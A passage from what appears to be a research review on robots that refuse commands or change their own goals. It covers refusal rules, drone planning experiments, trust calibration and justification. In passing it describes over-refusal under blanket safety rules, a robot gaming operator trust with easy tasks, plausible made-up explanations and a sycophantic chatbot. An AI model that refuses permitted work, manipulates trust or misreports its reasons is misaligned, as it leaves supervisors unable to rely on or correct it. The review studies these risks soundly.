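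| Normative permissibility | Whether doing it would violate a principle | The task could bring a beam down on a medic |

Most earlier robots that could refuse did so only when they lacked the knowledge or ability to comply. In *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) defend the last two conditions with examples of robots that do not check them. One robot follows a stranger down the street because he asked it to. Another tears a plank off the neighbour's fence because a contractor asked for one more floor plank.

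For these two conditions, the Nao uses a logical rule:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

Agent α adopts φ as a goal if it has an obligation to achieve φ and no permission to leave φ undone. Whether it has the obligation depends on the speaker's role. A supervisor's wish creates one, except for a reserved class of goals that only an administrator can assign. If φ could harm any agent, including the robot itself, every agent has permission to leave it undone.

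In the demonstration, the Nao stands at the edge of a surface and a person tells it to walk forward. The person has the authority to give the order, and the robot has no beliefs yet about danger, so it adopts the goal. Its walking routine first switches on the sonar, which detects no support ahead. The routine marks the goal as failed and records why, and the robot replies that it can't walk forward because there is no support.

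The person repeats the order. The robot now believes there is no support ahead and infers that walking could harm it. It therefore has permission not to walk, and the rule no longer produces a goal. "But, it is unsafe," it answers. The two refusals sound alike, but the robot tried to obey the first order and never adopted the second as a goal.

Then the person says, "I will catch you." Under the safety rule, the robot infers harm only when it knows of no exception, and this promise gives it one. When the person gives the order again, the robot adopts the goal and walks.

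Briggs and Scheutz describe no check on whether the person can catch the robot. A supervisor outside a damaged building could give a similarly unchecked assurance over the radio that the floor will hold. The researchers also demonstrated a robot refusing commands because of an obstacle or because the speaker lacked the right role. All of these demonstrations were proofs of concept with hand-written explanations. Briggs and Scheutz left systematic tests, including tests with people, to future work.

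### Weighing good effects against bad ones

Dannenhauer and colleagues object that the five conditions don't account for resources or risk, so the robot can't refuse a goal because it would take far more resources or be far more dangerous than the person assumed. Suppose the supervisor sends the rescue robot to fetch a spare battery from the next room, but a collapsed ceiling has turned a one-minute trip into a 40-minute one. The robot knows the way, can make the trip, has nothing more urgent to do, takes orders from her and would harm nobody, so it accepts. She would probably have withdrawn the order if she had known about the ceiling.

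The lack of numbers can also make the robot refuse too often. The safety rule applies to any possible harm, however slight or unlikely, regardless of what the task would achieve. Almost any task in a damaged building could harm someone, so a rescue robot with this rule would refuse nearly everything unless people kept supplying exceptions.

In *The Ideal Rebellion*, Boggs, Dannenhauer and colleagues (2018) studied goals that have both good and bad effects. In their simulation, an operator sends drones to spray invasive plants with herbicide, which also kills any endangered plants nearby. If a drone sees an endangered plant within range, it objects, gives its reason, and suggests other goals if it can find any. The operator then accepts an alternative or insists on the original goal. If the operator insists, the drone makes the final decision to comply or keep refusing.

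Boggs and colleagues ran five drones and one simulated operator on a 10 × 10 grid. They varied how often the operator insisted and how often the drones gave way. The share of invasive plants removed was about 60 percentage points higher when the operator always insisted than when the operator never did, and the share of endangered plants that survived was lower by about as much. The drones' willingness to give way changed these figures by only about 20 points, because it matters only after the operator has insisted.

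The drones' persistence improved the mission score when the researchers counted endangered plants double, lowered it when they counted invasive plants double, and made no difference when they weighted both equally. So a drone can't choose the right level of persistence without information on how much the team values each kind of plant.

The version of the agent that Boggs and colleagues tested objected whenever it saw an endangered plant in range, although they describe the agent as weighing costs and benefits. Random draws decided whether the operator insisted and whether the drone gave way. Only the researchers' scoring weighed one kind of plant against the other. Because the operator's insistence was random, it carried no information, unlike a real supervisor's.

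*Rebel Agents That Adapt to Goal Expectation Failures* (Mohammad, Cox and Molineaux, 2020) describes an agent that expects each goal it has achieved to stay achieved unless some agent undoes it. The first time this expectation fails, the agent starts checking its remaining goals and refuses any goal whose pursuit would undo another.

In one example, an agent has five goals, which are to remove two invasive plants and preserve three native ones. Its first spraying kills one invasive plant and one native plant. A second spraying would kill the other invasive plant and both surviving native plants, so the agent refuses. It achieves three of its five goals, while an agent that never refuses achieves two.

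Mohammad and colleagues ran 2,000 simulated scenarios with between one and 20 goals each, and the agent that could refuse achieved a larger share of its goals. This result follows almost directly from counting the goals. If spraying would remove one invasive plant and kill at least one native, refusing to spray gives up one goal and saves at least one. Spraying can be the better choice only when it would remove several invasive plants at once.

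Counting goals also treats them all as equally important. A rescue robot that followed this rule would refuse to reach a survivor if doing so meant knocking over a radio relay it had correctly set up earlier. The plant agent also starts checking only after it has killed a native plant. Mohammad and colleagues propose that such an agent learn from its failures when its model of an action is wrong, but they left learning out of these experiments.

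### How R-HTN repairs a plan

An agent can also accept an order and then object to particular steps in carrying it out. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo took this approach in *R-HTN* (February 2026). They were motivated partly by experiments by Gartenberg and colleagues, in which people controlling several drones often failed to reroute them around airspace that had unexpectedly become restricted.

HTN stands for "hierarchical task network", a planning method that breaks each task into smaller tasks until only single actions remain. Suppose a drone has to reach a brown cell several rows above it. The planner splits this task into "move up one cell" and "reach the brown cell". The drone makes the move and observes the world again, and the planner splits the remaining task the same way. When the drone is next to the brown cell, the task becomes a single move.

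The agent also has standing rules, such as "stay out of hazard zones". (*R-HTN* calls these directives, a word that Briggs and Scheutz use for commands.) Each rule is a function δ that returns True for any state that breaks it. Before the agent takes action a in state s, it goes through these steps:

1. It checks whether the present state breaks any rule, which means that δ(s) is True.
2. If not, it predicts the state that the action would produce, and checks whether δ(a(s)) is True.
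3. If either check finds a violation, a repair procedure changes the task list, and the agent starts again with the new list.
4. If neither does, the agent takes the action and observes the result.

The designer has to write the repair procedure for each kind of task. For the drones, it lists the moves that break no rule, A(s), and picks the one that ends nearest to the goal g:

a* = argmin over a ∈ A(s) of dist(a(s), g)

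Distance here is the number of rows plus the number of columns between two cells.

In an example from *R-HTN*, drone 3 is heading for a pink cell, and its task list is "move down, then reach pink". Moving down would take it into a hazard zone. To put invented coordinates on the grid, let the drone be in column 10, row 10, with rows numbered from the top, and the pink cell in column 7, row 14. The drone could safely move up, left or right:

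| Move | Columns to go | Rows to go | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Left | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Right | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Left is the shortest, so the repaired list is "move left, then reach pink". After that move, the drone plans again from its new cell and can take the direct route if the hazard zone has disappeared by then. The drone keeps its goal throughout and changes only its plan.

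Muñoz-Avila and colleagues call this agent adaptive. They compared it with a nonadaptive agent, which stops and waits for a new command when it would otherwise break a rule, and a compliant agent, which ignores the rules.

### The drone and game tests

The drone test used a grid of 20 by 20 cells with 10 hazard zones, each two cells square. A simulated user sent each of five drones to a different, randomly chosen destination. At every time step the hazard zones could jump to new places, with a probability that the researchers set at 11 levels from 0% to 50%. They ran 100 episodes at each level for each type of agent. These are the averages per episode for all five drones together:

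| Agent | Goals reached, out of 5 | Rule violations | Penalty points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 4 to 4.5 | 0 | About half the compliant agents' total |
| Compliant | 2 to 3 | 4 to 6 | 140 to 160 |
| Nonadaptive | 2 to 2.5 | 0 | Fewest |

The adaptive drones missed some goals because a hazard zone covered the destination, and others because they ran out of points while taking a detour. The nonadaptive drones collected the fewest penalty points, mainly because they often gave up.

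The size of the penalties explains much of the compliant drones' poor performance. Each drone started with 38 points and stopped when it had none left. An ordinary step used 1 point, and a step into, out of or within a hazard zone used 20. A drone that entered a zone therefore had at most 18 points left and could not leave, so its mission failed unless the zone jumped away or the drone was already at its destination. If a hazardous step had used 2 points, many compliant drones would have flown straight through and arrived. The test shows that detours help when hazards are nearly fatal, but a designer would need other evidence for milder hazards.

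Muñoz-Avila and colleagues also turned the simulation into a game in which the hazard zones became monsters and a single character had to collect gold. A character that met a monster fought it to the death with even odds, so the rule "never share a cell with a monster" gave the character a cowardly personality. The adaptive character walked around monsters and abandoned its assigned gold if a monster was on it. It never died and collected the most gold. The compliant character died in more than half of the episodes. The nonadaptive character never died, but it stopped at the first monster in its way and collected about as little gold as the compliant one.

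### What the tests can support

The adaptive and nonadaptive agents' perfect record follows from their design. They check each move before making it, their moves always have the predicted effect, and hazard zones never land on top of them, so only a programming error could make them break the rule. A real drone could still break it if wind pushed it sideways, which the researchers leave to future work.

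The number of goals reached is more informative, because a cautious agent could easily have failed to reach any. But the researchers didn't compare the adaptive agent with an ordinary planner that treats hazard cells as walls, although they grant that avoiding hazard zones can be "compiled away as a safety constraint". Such a planner might have done just as well, and few people would call its avoidance of hazards rebellion.

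They suggest real rebellion would begin if a drone concluded it had to cross a hazard zone to avoid a crash. The drone would then have to decide which rule to break. When two rules conflict, the present system picks one arbitrarily. The rescue robot might have rules to stay out of unstable corridors and not to leave an injured person alone. If the only injured person is in an unstable corridor, neither the supervisor nor the engineer could predict what the robot would do.

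The simulated user assigned destinations at random and had no expectations that a detour could violate. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues would like future versions to explain their disobedience and let the user override it. Currently, an adaptive drone does not explain its detour, and the user cannot order it to fly through the zone.

### Limits set before the mission

The drones in *R-HTN* look only one action ahead. That was enough on a grid where the researchers always left a gap between hazard zones, but an agent that can't retrace its steps could reach a dead end even if it followed every rule. Designers can guard against this by working out before the mission which behaviour will be safe in every situation they allow for.

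Aha's group did so in the Situated Decision Process, which directs a team of autonomous vehicles and later led to GRIM, the disaster-relief system. An operator sends goals to a mission manager, which does the goal reasoning using the Goal Lifecycle. The mission manager draws up a schedule of commands for its chosen goal, and other components interpret the schedule and assign the commands to individual vehicles. Each vehicle carries out its commands through a finite-state controller, a fixed table that specifies which behaviour to switch to in each situation the vehicle can detect.

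Software generates this controller from a specification, using a method from Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning*. The specification is in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" (□) and "eventually" (◇) to ordinary logic. It has the form

φ_e ⇒ φ_s

where φ_e describes how the environment may behave and φ_s how the vehicle must behave in response. Each side has three parts: the possible starting states, the changes that may happen from one step to the next, and conditions that must keep coming true, however long the mission lasts (□◇).

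For the rescue robot, φ_s might include these requirements:

- □ ¬(in corridor C): never enter corridor C.
- □ (battery low ⇒ returning to base): whenever the battery is low, be on the way back.

Any controller the software generates will satisfy both requirements in every environment that φ_e allows. If no such controller exists, the software fails to produce one. A designer whose rules conflict in some permitted situation therefore finds out before the mission, whereas an *R-HTN* agent would discover the conflict only when it arose and choose arbitrarily.

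The controllers in the Situated Decision Process also have a form of refusal built in. Each vehicle has "health sensors" that check the conditions it needs to pursue a goal, such as enough fuel to reach it. If one of these conditions fails, the vehicle switches to a contingency behaviour, such as landing or going back to refuel, even if the mission manager has told it to do something else.

So the mission manager can change goals freely, and the vehicles will still stay within the specified limits. The engineer could count on the robot to keep out of corridor C whether it was mapping the east wing or looking for the caller, but she couldn't count on getting her map, because the controller guarantees that the vehicle will pursue whatever goal the mission manager gives it, when conditions allow. If the mission manager switches the goal from mapping to finding the caller, the controller will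 pursue the new goal just as reliably.

The guarantee also depends on φ_e. The formula "if φ_e then φ_s" is true whenever φ_e is false, so once the environment does something the designer ruled out, a controller can satisfy the formula and still break every rule in φ_s. D’Ippolito, Braberman and colleagues warn in *Robust Degradation and Enhancement of Robot Mission Behaviour in Unpredictable Environments* that such methods "critically rely on the validity of the environment models", and that designers can't avoid simplifying those models. Just 20 true-or-false facts allow 2²⁰ combinations, or just over a million, so a designer has strong reasons to leave facts out.

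The controller also responds to the vehicle's sensor readings, which may be wrong. When Aha's group tested a goal reasoning agent on an underwater vehicle, the low-level control software at one point couldn't determine how the vehicle was moving. The vehicle strayed well off course, and the agent received no report of it. A rescue robot with the same fault could drive into corridor C even though its controller was following the specification exactly, based on the position it had received.

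## What happens to trust when an agent refuses or changes a goal?

The engineer can't check the robot's position readings or its controller. When the robot's map arrives, she has to decide whether to send the medics in without first walking the corridors herself. If she sends them in unchecked corridors, she is trusting the robot, in the sense that she is willing to be vulnerable to its choices.

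### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is a behavior. The engineer may distrust the robot but rely on its map because she has no other, or trust the robot but still walk the corridors because the rules require it.

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the agent is in the situation at hand, so more trust isn't always better. The engineer may send medics into danger if she trusts an unreliable robot, but she will waste time checking correct maps if she distrusts a reliable one.

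Calibrating trust is harder when the agent can change its goals. The engineer can trust the robot with a known task, such as mapping a corridor, if she believes it can do the task, and its past maps are good evidence that it can. To trust it to choose goals, she also has to believe that it will drop the map only for something more important, and a hundred good maps are almost no evidence of that. Suppose its maps are right 95% of the time, but its decisions to change goals are right only 70% of the time. If she trusts the robot equally in both, she will probably trust its goal changes too much or, after one bad change, trust its maps too little.

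*Steps Towards Satisficing Distributed Dynamic Team Trust* (Hunt, Baber and colleagues, 2023) divides trust into capability, predictability and integrity. A teammate has capability if it is the most suitable one for the task, predictability if its actions fit the team's goals and the situation, and integrity if it acts in support of the team and its principles. The robot's maps are evidence of its capability, but a change of goal bears mainly on its predictability and integrity.

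Unusually, Hunt and colleagues judge the integrity of each action in context, rather than treating it as a fixed trait of the agent. Teammates might not mind a selfish action that affects nobody else, but they would object if the agent chose it over helping one of them. The history of these judgements forms the agent's reputation.

### How a refusal can lower or raise trust

In 2018, Aha's group pointed out that turning down a goal can cost an agent some of its operator's trust, but that she may trust it more to act alone if its objection shows expertise.

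Which of these happens should depend largely on whether she can tell that the refusal was warranted. Suppose the engineer is 90% sure her robot is good, meaning that it refuses few orders and nearly always has a reason when it does. A bad robot would refuse more often, usually without a reason. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Refusals per 1,000 orders | Good robot | Bad robot |
|---|---|---|
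| Warranted | 45 | 20 |
| Unwarranted | 5 | 180 |

If the robot refuses an order and she never learns why, her confidence that it is a good robot should fall from 90% to 69%. Her confidence should instead rise to 95% if she learns that the refusal was warranted, and fall to 20% if she learns that it wasn't. So a robot that is right to refuse will still lose trust if it can't explain why.

Aha's group also suggested that trust affects whether an agent refuses. The rescue robot has more reason to object to an order if it trusts its own judgement that the voice belongs to a survivor. It might also consider how much the supervisor trusts that judgement, and whether it trusts the rest of the team to cope with the disruption. The team's reaction may then change how much the robot trusts them. If the supervisor dismisses a warning that turns out to be correct, the robot might give her next answer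 less weight.

These were ideas for future agents. One of them, having a robot object less when it estimates that people don't trust its judgement, could mean that a supervisor who wrongly distrusts the robot hears fewer of the warnings that might change her mind.

### Inverse trust

An agent that takes people's trust into account needs to estimate it. Most computational measures of trust tell an agent how far to trust others. Floyd, Drinkwater and Aha (2014), in *Case-Based Behavior Adaptation Using an Inverse Trust Metric*, studied the inverse problem of how an agent can estimate others' trust in it. A robot can't observe its operator's opinion, and asking may be impractical during a rescue that lasts for days. But the robot can observe its own performance, which earlier research had found to be the strongest indicator of people's trust in robots.

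The robot goes through these steps:

1. It scores each command +1 if it completes the task, and −1 if it fails or the operator interrupts it.
2. It multiplies each score by a weight between 0 and 1. An interruption because the robot was slow would probably count for less than one because it injured somebody.
3. It adds up the results since it last changed its behaviour: Trust = Σ wᵢ · cmdᵢ, where cmdᵢ is the score for command i and wᵢ is its weight.
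4. If the total reaches an upper threshold, the robot concludes that its behaviour is trustworthy and keeps it. If the total falls to a lower threshold, it tries a different behaviour. In between, it carries on and keeps counting.

Floyd and colleagues set the thresholds at +5 and −5. If slowness has a weight of 0.5, ten interruptions in a row for slowness bring the total to −5, and the robot changes its behaviour.

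To choose a new behaviour, the robot starts from the rejected one that took longest to reach −5, on the assumption that it was the least bad. It then makes the smallest change that produces a combination of settings it hasn't tried. After a successful search, it stores the behaviours that failed, how quickly each failed, and the behaviour that worked. If a later operator rejects similar behaviours about as quickly, the robot goes straight to the one that worked before.

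Floyd and colleagues tested this on a simulated vehicle driving between two points in a town. It could choose among 20 speeds and 20 distances to keep from obstacles. A simulated operator who cared about speed had a 95% chance of interrupting a journey that took over 15 seconds and a 5% chance of interrupting after a collision. An operator who cared about safety had the reverse chances, and a balanced operator had a 95% chance of interrupting in either case. The table gives the average number of behaviours the robot tried before it found a trustworthy one, over 500 trials per row.

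| Simulated operator | Without stored cases | With stored cases |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-focused | 20.3 | 1.6 |
| Safety-focused | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Balanced | 27.0 | 1.8 |
| Chosen at random each time | 14.6 | 1.6 |

The robot settled on speeds of at least 3.5 metres per second for the two operators who cared about speed, and on distances of at least 0.4 metres for the two who cared about safety. It also found problems that a designer could easily have missed. Floyd, Drinkwater and Aha report in *Adapting Autonomous Behavior Using an Inverse Trust Estimation* that a distance of 0.9 metres never satisfied an operator who cared about speed, because it sent the robot through a gap so narrow that the robot had to slow down. At 0.8 metres the robot passed through the gap easily, and at 1.0 metres it took a slightly longer but much easier route.

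The simulated operators had probabilities of interrupting but no attitudes, so the tests show that a robot can learn what makes a program interrupt it. Floyd and colleagues cite some support from research with people. In a study by Kaniarasu and colleagues, a similar count, of warnings and manual takeovers, agreed closely with operators' answers to trust surveys.

The robot treats every interruption as a sign of dissatisfaction, which is a more serious problem for a team whose goals change. Floyd and colleagues acknowledge that an operator might interrupt because her own goals have changed, but they assume this is rare, whereas it would be common in a rescue. If a supervisor kept redirecting the robot as news came in, it would conclude that it was driving badly and change its speed.

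They suggested that a robot able to reason about its own goals and the operator's could recognise such changes. By 2018, Aha's group had not built such a robot and had tested inverse trust only in agents with fixed goals. One plan was to add a motivator for trust to M-ARTUE, the agent that weighs its social, exploratory and opportunistic needs. The combination of inverse trust and goal reasoning still seems untested.

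### Should an agent try to be trusted?

An agent that acts to increase people's trust may avoid refusing orders even when it should. Under the inverse trust formula, a refused order would presumably count as a failure, because the robot didn't complete it. Five refusals of dangerous orders, each with a weight of 1, would bring the total to −5. If the robot could adjust how readily it refuses, it might then refuse less often.

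Mirsky describes a version of ChatGPT that became so agreeable that OpenAI's chief executive called it annoying. The company added checks for sycophancy to its quality testing.

An agent can also value the team's results and treat trust only as a means to them. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) describes experiments in which a robot handled bottles, a can and a glass while a person could intervene. A robot with a model of human trust began with the bottles, where little could go wrong, and left the glass until last. In an online experiment with about 200 people, its teams earned significantly higher rewards than those of a robot that didn't plan ahead in this way (F(1,199) = 7.81, p = 0.006). That F value implies that the choice of robot explained about 4% of the variation in rewards, a small effect. People intervened 54% less often when the trust-aware robot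 handled the can and 31% less often when it handled the glass. In a version with a physical robot, participants never intervened for the can and intervened 71% less often for the glass.

This is better evidence than the inverse trust simulations, because real people changed their behavior. But moving a bottle safely is only weak evidence that a robot can be trusted with a glass, so a clumsy robot could benefit from the same tactic. The rescue robot could likewise build trust with easy maps and then use it to win acceptance for a doubtful goal change.

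### Experiments on protest and tact

Early experiments examined whether a robot's protest could change what its operator did. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks*, Briggs, Gessell and colleagues (2014) had people work with a small robot, either humanoid or non-humanoid, that objected aloud to a command. The robot's appearance made no significant difference to how participants behaved or how much agency they thought it had.

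The robots in that experiment spoke, so people might have been responding to the voice more than to the objection. Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz investigated this in *When Robots Object* and found evidence that a protest in words can be useful even if the robot doesn't speak it. That is encouraging for a rescue robot that may have to send its objection as text. However, an operator who gives way to a protest doesn't necessarily trust the robot more. She might feel sorry for it or want to avoid an argument.

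The wording of a refusal also affects how people see the robot. In *Tact in Noncompliance*, Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019) showed 58 people in the United States videos of a robot teaching two students to play Battleship. When one student leaves the room, the other asks the robot to give a hint or to check the absent student's wallet for money. The robot replies with a gentle question, such as "Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?", or with a rebuke. Each participant watched all four combinations of request and reply.

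Jackson and colleagues report their results as Bayes factors, which give how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. They found overwhelming evidence that people thought the rebuke too harsh for the student who wanted a hint (a factor of about 89,000). Only this combination of reply and request clearly made the robot less likeable (96). A gentle reply about the wallet did not meaningfully reduce the robot's likeability, although there was weak evidence that people found the reply not harsh enough (2.7). Jackson and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of the gentler reply.

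The experiment measured likeability rather than trust, and its participants saw the student and the robot as nearly equal in power. The advice is sensible for a tutor, but a gentle question over the radio might leave a supervisor unsure whether the robot had refused.

### Warranted and unwarranted refusals

Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, measured trust directly. They gave 54 people, mostly young adults in Ukraine, ten short written scenarios in which somebody asks a robot to do something clearly risky, such as lifting a crate that is too heavy for it. For each scenario, each participant read one of three responses, chosen at random, and rated the robot on scales from 1 to 7.

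| Robot's response | Average trust, out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Complies unsafely | 2.84 |
| Refuses and expresses concern about harm | 6.11 |
| Refuses and offers a safer alternative | 6.20 |

A difference of more than three points on a seven-point scale is very large, and it shows that people reading about a robot trust it more when it refuses an order they can see is dangerous. In terms of the earlier calculation, these readers know that the refusal was warranted, whereas the engineer may know only that her map is late. The scenarios contained no unwarranted refusals and no refusals without a reason, and nobody lost anything when the robot refused.

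Kuzmenko and Shvai also built a simulator in which agents learn when to refuse. Its reward function addresses the worry about agents that seek trust. It includes a bonus for refusing orders that really are risky, and a penalty for too much trust as well as too little:

penalty = max(0, l − trust, trust − h)

Simulated trust ranges from 0 to 1, and the acceptable band is from l = 0.6 to h = 0.8. A trust level of 0.95 is 0.15 above the band, so the penalty is 0.15 before weighting.

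The idea is good, but the band doesn't represent calibrated trust. Its midpoint of 0.7 is the average trust rating from the written scenarios, about a third of which showed a robot complying unsafely. A different mix of responses would have produced a different target. The target is also the same for safe and dangerous agents. The penalty had little effect too. When agents were tested with the kinds of simulated people they had trained with, trust averaged 0.94 or more, well above the band.

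The simulator can't show how people respond to unjustified refusals either, because simulated trust goes up whenever the agent explains a refusal, whether or not the order was risky. In one set of 100 episodes, 22% of an agent's refusals were unjustified, but average trust in the agent was 0.98.

When Kuzmenko and Shvai stopped agents from asking for clarification or proposing alternatives, the agents became much worse at deciding when to refuse. The agents' F1 score, which falls when an agent refuses without justification or fails to refuse when it should, dropped from 0.81 to 0.46.

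### Goal changes, errors and repair

If a robot doesn't deliver a map that an engineer needs, it may have got lost or may have decided to do something else. She is without the map in both cases, but should probably draw different conclusions. An error is evidence about the robot's capability, while a change of goal is evidence about what it will put ahead of her needs.

Plain errors do reduce trust. *The role of successful human-robot interaction on trust* (2021) reports an experiment in which people whose cooperative robot had failed trusted it significantly less than people whose robot had not. The robot communicated little about the failure and gave no reasons for it, so an explanation might have prevented some of the loss of trust.

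A refusal could damage trust more than an error. A second paper called *When Robots Say No* (2025), on how trust recovers after an explanation, argues that people may see a robot as more actively responsible for the effect on the team when it declines to help than when it makes a mistake. The same reasoning applies to a robot that abandons a goal, since that is also a choice.

*Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot* (2021) comes closest to testing this. A person and a robot search for targets over 10 to 15 rounds, and the person can't see what the robot is doing. In one condition, the robot sometimes picks targets that cost the team 100 points. In the other, it picks targets that cost the team 100 points and add 100 to its own score. After each round, the person decides whether to accept the robot's results before seeing them, so accepting them is a risk.

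The team loses the same amount in both conditions, so any difference in trust would come from the robot's apparent motive. But taking points for itself is different from stopping mapping to look for a survivor. An experiment on goal changes would need a third condition, in which the robot gives up the team's points for something the person might agree is more important.

When a robot loses communication, its teammates can also think it has abandoned its goal, even if the goal hasn't changed. *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (2024) describes an experiment in which 20 members of the public and two emergency services professionals went on a simulated mission with two robots. The robots either cooperated or went through a communications outage, and the researchers examined how trust developed and whether the team could repair it quickly.

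No published experiment seems to separate a deliberate change of goal from a plain error. This fits a wider pattern. In *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, a review of 133 studies of people working with agents, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) judge that researchers often neglect adaptability, although real teams need it.

After a goal change, a team may not need to restore trust fully. The 2025 paper on trust recovery suggests aiming for a "good enough" level that lets the team continue, which may also avoid overtrust. Hunt and colleagues call this satisficing, or reaching the minimum that the situation requires. They assume that trust across a whole team is limited by its weakest part, but that a task needs sufficient trust only among the members who carry it out. If the robot comes back from the west wing and offers to finish the map, the engineer has to trust it enough to use that map. The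 team can address the medics' doubts about the robot's judgement later, unless the medics have to follow it down a corridor. Hunt and colleagues propose a search mission experiment to study this kind of trust but report no results.

### Can trust rest on agreed goals and rules?

People in a team often disagree about what matters most, and a robot's priorities may match nobody's. Hunt and colleagues doubt that anyone can write down social values clearly enough for a machine to judge its actions by them. They think people and robots can still align on goals and on legal principles that limit how the team may pursue them, with values left to the people involved.

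They illustrate the difference with a team that has to defuse a bomb. Defusing it is the goal, and a legal principle might require the team to do so without loss of life. Social values might favour defusing it even if one person would die, provided that many others would be saved. By its own values, the team might accept a death as long as it could continue its mission.

For many goal changes, agreement on goals and rules is probably enough for trust. If the team has agreed that the robot will stop mapping when it finds a gas leak, the engineer can trust it to do so without knowing what else it values. The law can also rule out some goals. But mapping the east wing and looking for a caller may both be legal and acceptable to the team. Choosing between them requires a priority, which Hunt and colleagues would leave to people. When values conflict, they call for negotiation between teammates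 or a decision by a higher authority, and neither is possible if the radio is down.

A team can settle some priorities in advance, and the way a robot is designed to refuse orders affects how easily people can predict its refusals. Slavkovik and colleagues describe machines that refuse anything in a predefined set, such as all requests made in an unsafe environment. Others start checking an order only when it crosses a threshold, such as by interrupting a task in progress. A third kind learns from experience which orders to question. A predefined set makes refusals simple to justify, and an engineer who has read it can trust the robot to follow it even if she disagrees with the robot about everything else. However, a predefined set copes badly with new situations.

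## What must an agent be able to say to justify a goal change?

When a situation falls outside any predefined set, the robot can't defend its choice by citing a rule the engineer has read. If it comes back from the west wing without a map and she asks why, it might answer, "The caller had priority 9 and the map had priority 7."

The answer correctly identifies the two numbers that made the robot turn west, but it doesn't help her decide whether the robot was right. If a programmer had typed the 9 by mistake, or had assigned a 9 to inspecting vending machines, the robot could have given an equally correct answer.

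The robot has given an explanation, an account of what led it to change its goal. She wanted a justification, an account of why the change was right according to the goals, rules or values the team accepts. It might have said, "I heard someone calling for help, no crew had reported being in the west wing, and our incident plan puts trapped people ahead of mapping." She can check the first two claims, and she has already accepted the plan.

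### Justified agency

*Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency* (Langley, 2019) defines justified agency in terms of two other abilities. An agent has explainable agency if it can give the reasons for its activities on request. It has normative agency if it follows the norms of its society as far as possible. An agent with justified agency follows those norms and explains its activities in terms of them.

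Langley's example is a man driving a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital. He speeds, runs red lights and drives on the pavement, but takes care not to hit anyone. Afterwards he says that he thought his friend's life was in danger, and that this mattered more than traffic law or politeness. His explanation includes both the norms he broke and the one he put above them. The robot's explanation should likewise mention the map, because the engineer has lost it and wants to know whether the robot considered that.

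Langley suggests that any agent with the first two abilities will have the third without extra mechanisms, because a designer can store norms in much the same way as goals. He presents this as a hypothesis and proposes testing it in simulated city driving or disaster rescue. He also lists problems that designers still have to solve, such as norms that conflict or apply only in some contexts. His definition refers to society's norms, which a team may not share, so an agent could meet the definition by citing a norm that the engineer rejects.

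An account can also cite good norms but be false. Suppose the robot went west because its exploration score was high, then told the engineer that it had wanted to save a life. Langley rejects plausible stories that an agent makes up afterwards, and a language model can produce such stories fluently. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021), in *Explaining in Time*, propose a robot architecture that rules out such stories by design, because the robot justifies its actions by citing the same normative principles that determine them.

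### The delivery drone

Dannenhauer and colleagues work through the questions a supervisor might ask about a delivery drone. She has told it to collect a package, take it to a drop-off point and return to where it started. A body of water lies on the direct route. She isn't at the scene, so she can't see what the drone sees.

| Variant | What the supervisor sees | What she might wrongly infer | What corrects her |
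|---|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed preference | The drone takes a longer route around the water | It is pursuing another goal | It considers flying over water dangerous |
| Fire and low fuel | At the water's edge it turns and goes around the water the other way, and later it flies home across it | It picked up a second package and delivered that too | A fire blocked its path, and it then had too little fuel to avoid the water |
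| Crash victim | It flies to a hospital and comes home without making the delivery | It has malfunctioned or lost its way | It found a seriously injured driver, and carrying him used the fuel it needed for the delivery |

Only the crash makes the drone change its goal. In the other two variants it changes or chooses a plan, but the supervisor may still suspect a new goal. Dannenhauer and colleagues warn that people who know an agent can change its goals may be quicker to blame anything unexpected on a goal change. So the agent must also be able to show that its goal has stayed the same.

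In the first variant, the supervisor asks whether the drone took the most efficient route. The drone says yes, the most direct one given its preferences. This is true but could mislead her, because she doesn't know its preferences. She learns about the water only when she asks why the drone didn't fly over it. A more helpful drone would have mentioned the water first.

In the crash variant, the supervisor asks the drone why it helped the victim instead of completing the delivery. It replies that it is programmed to save lives and that the driver seemed badly hurt. The first reason alone is like the robot's priority of 9. It justifies the change only because the supervisor presumably also thinks that saving a life matters more than a delivery. The second reason is a claim she can check, perhaps against the drone's video. But the drone doesn't mention whether an ambulance was on its way or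 whether it had considered what was in the package. If the package contained blood for a transfusion, she would need to know both.

Dannenhauer and colleagues wrote these dialogues as illustrations. In 2018 they knew of no planning agent that could reject a goal and explain why.

### What the agent has to record

To answer such questions, an agent needs a record of its decision. Langley wants it to save the alternatives it considered and its reasons for preferring one, index them so it can find them again, and give no more detail than needed to answer the question. For a goal change, the record should cover the discrepancy, its diagnosis, the candidate goals and the rule the agent used to choose among them. This invented entry for the rescue robot uses the payoffs from the earlier example in which its radio was dead.

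| Part of the record | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy | 14:02: expected silence, heard a voice from the west | What changed? |
| Diagnosis | 70% a survivor nobody is helping; 30% another crew, a radio or an echo | Why did you think it mattered? |
| Candidate goals | Finish the map; find the caller. Asking the supervisor was impossible with no radio | Why didn't you check with me? |
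| Selection rule | Highest expected value: caller 1, map 0 | Why this goal? |

If the robot saved only its winning diagnosis, the supervisor couldn't tell whether it had considered another crew. The record shows that the decision was close, so saving only the winning goal would make the robot seem more certain than it was.

Even this record is only enough to explain the goal change, not to justify it. The robot valued finding a survivor at +10 and a wasted trip at −20, and a supervisor who disagrees with the result will want to know where those numbers came from. So the robot should also record who set them, when, and under what assumptions.

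Provenance is a record of where something came from. *Provenance-Based Assessment of Plans in Context* (2020) uses it to help operators examine a machine's plans, including each plan's core assumptions, the variety of its information sources and how much it relies on individual actors. The same approach would suit goals. If the robot had linked "find the caller" to the assumption that no crew was in the west wing, a supervisor who knew a crew was there could see at once that this goal was in doubt but the map was not.

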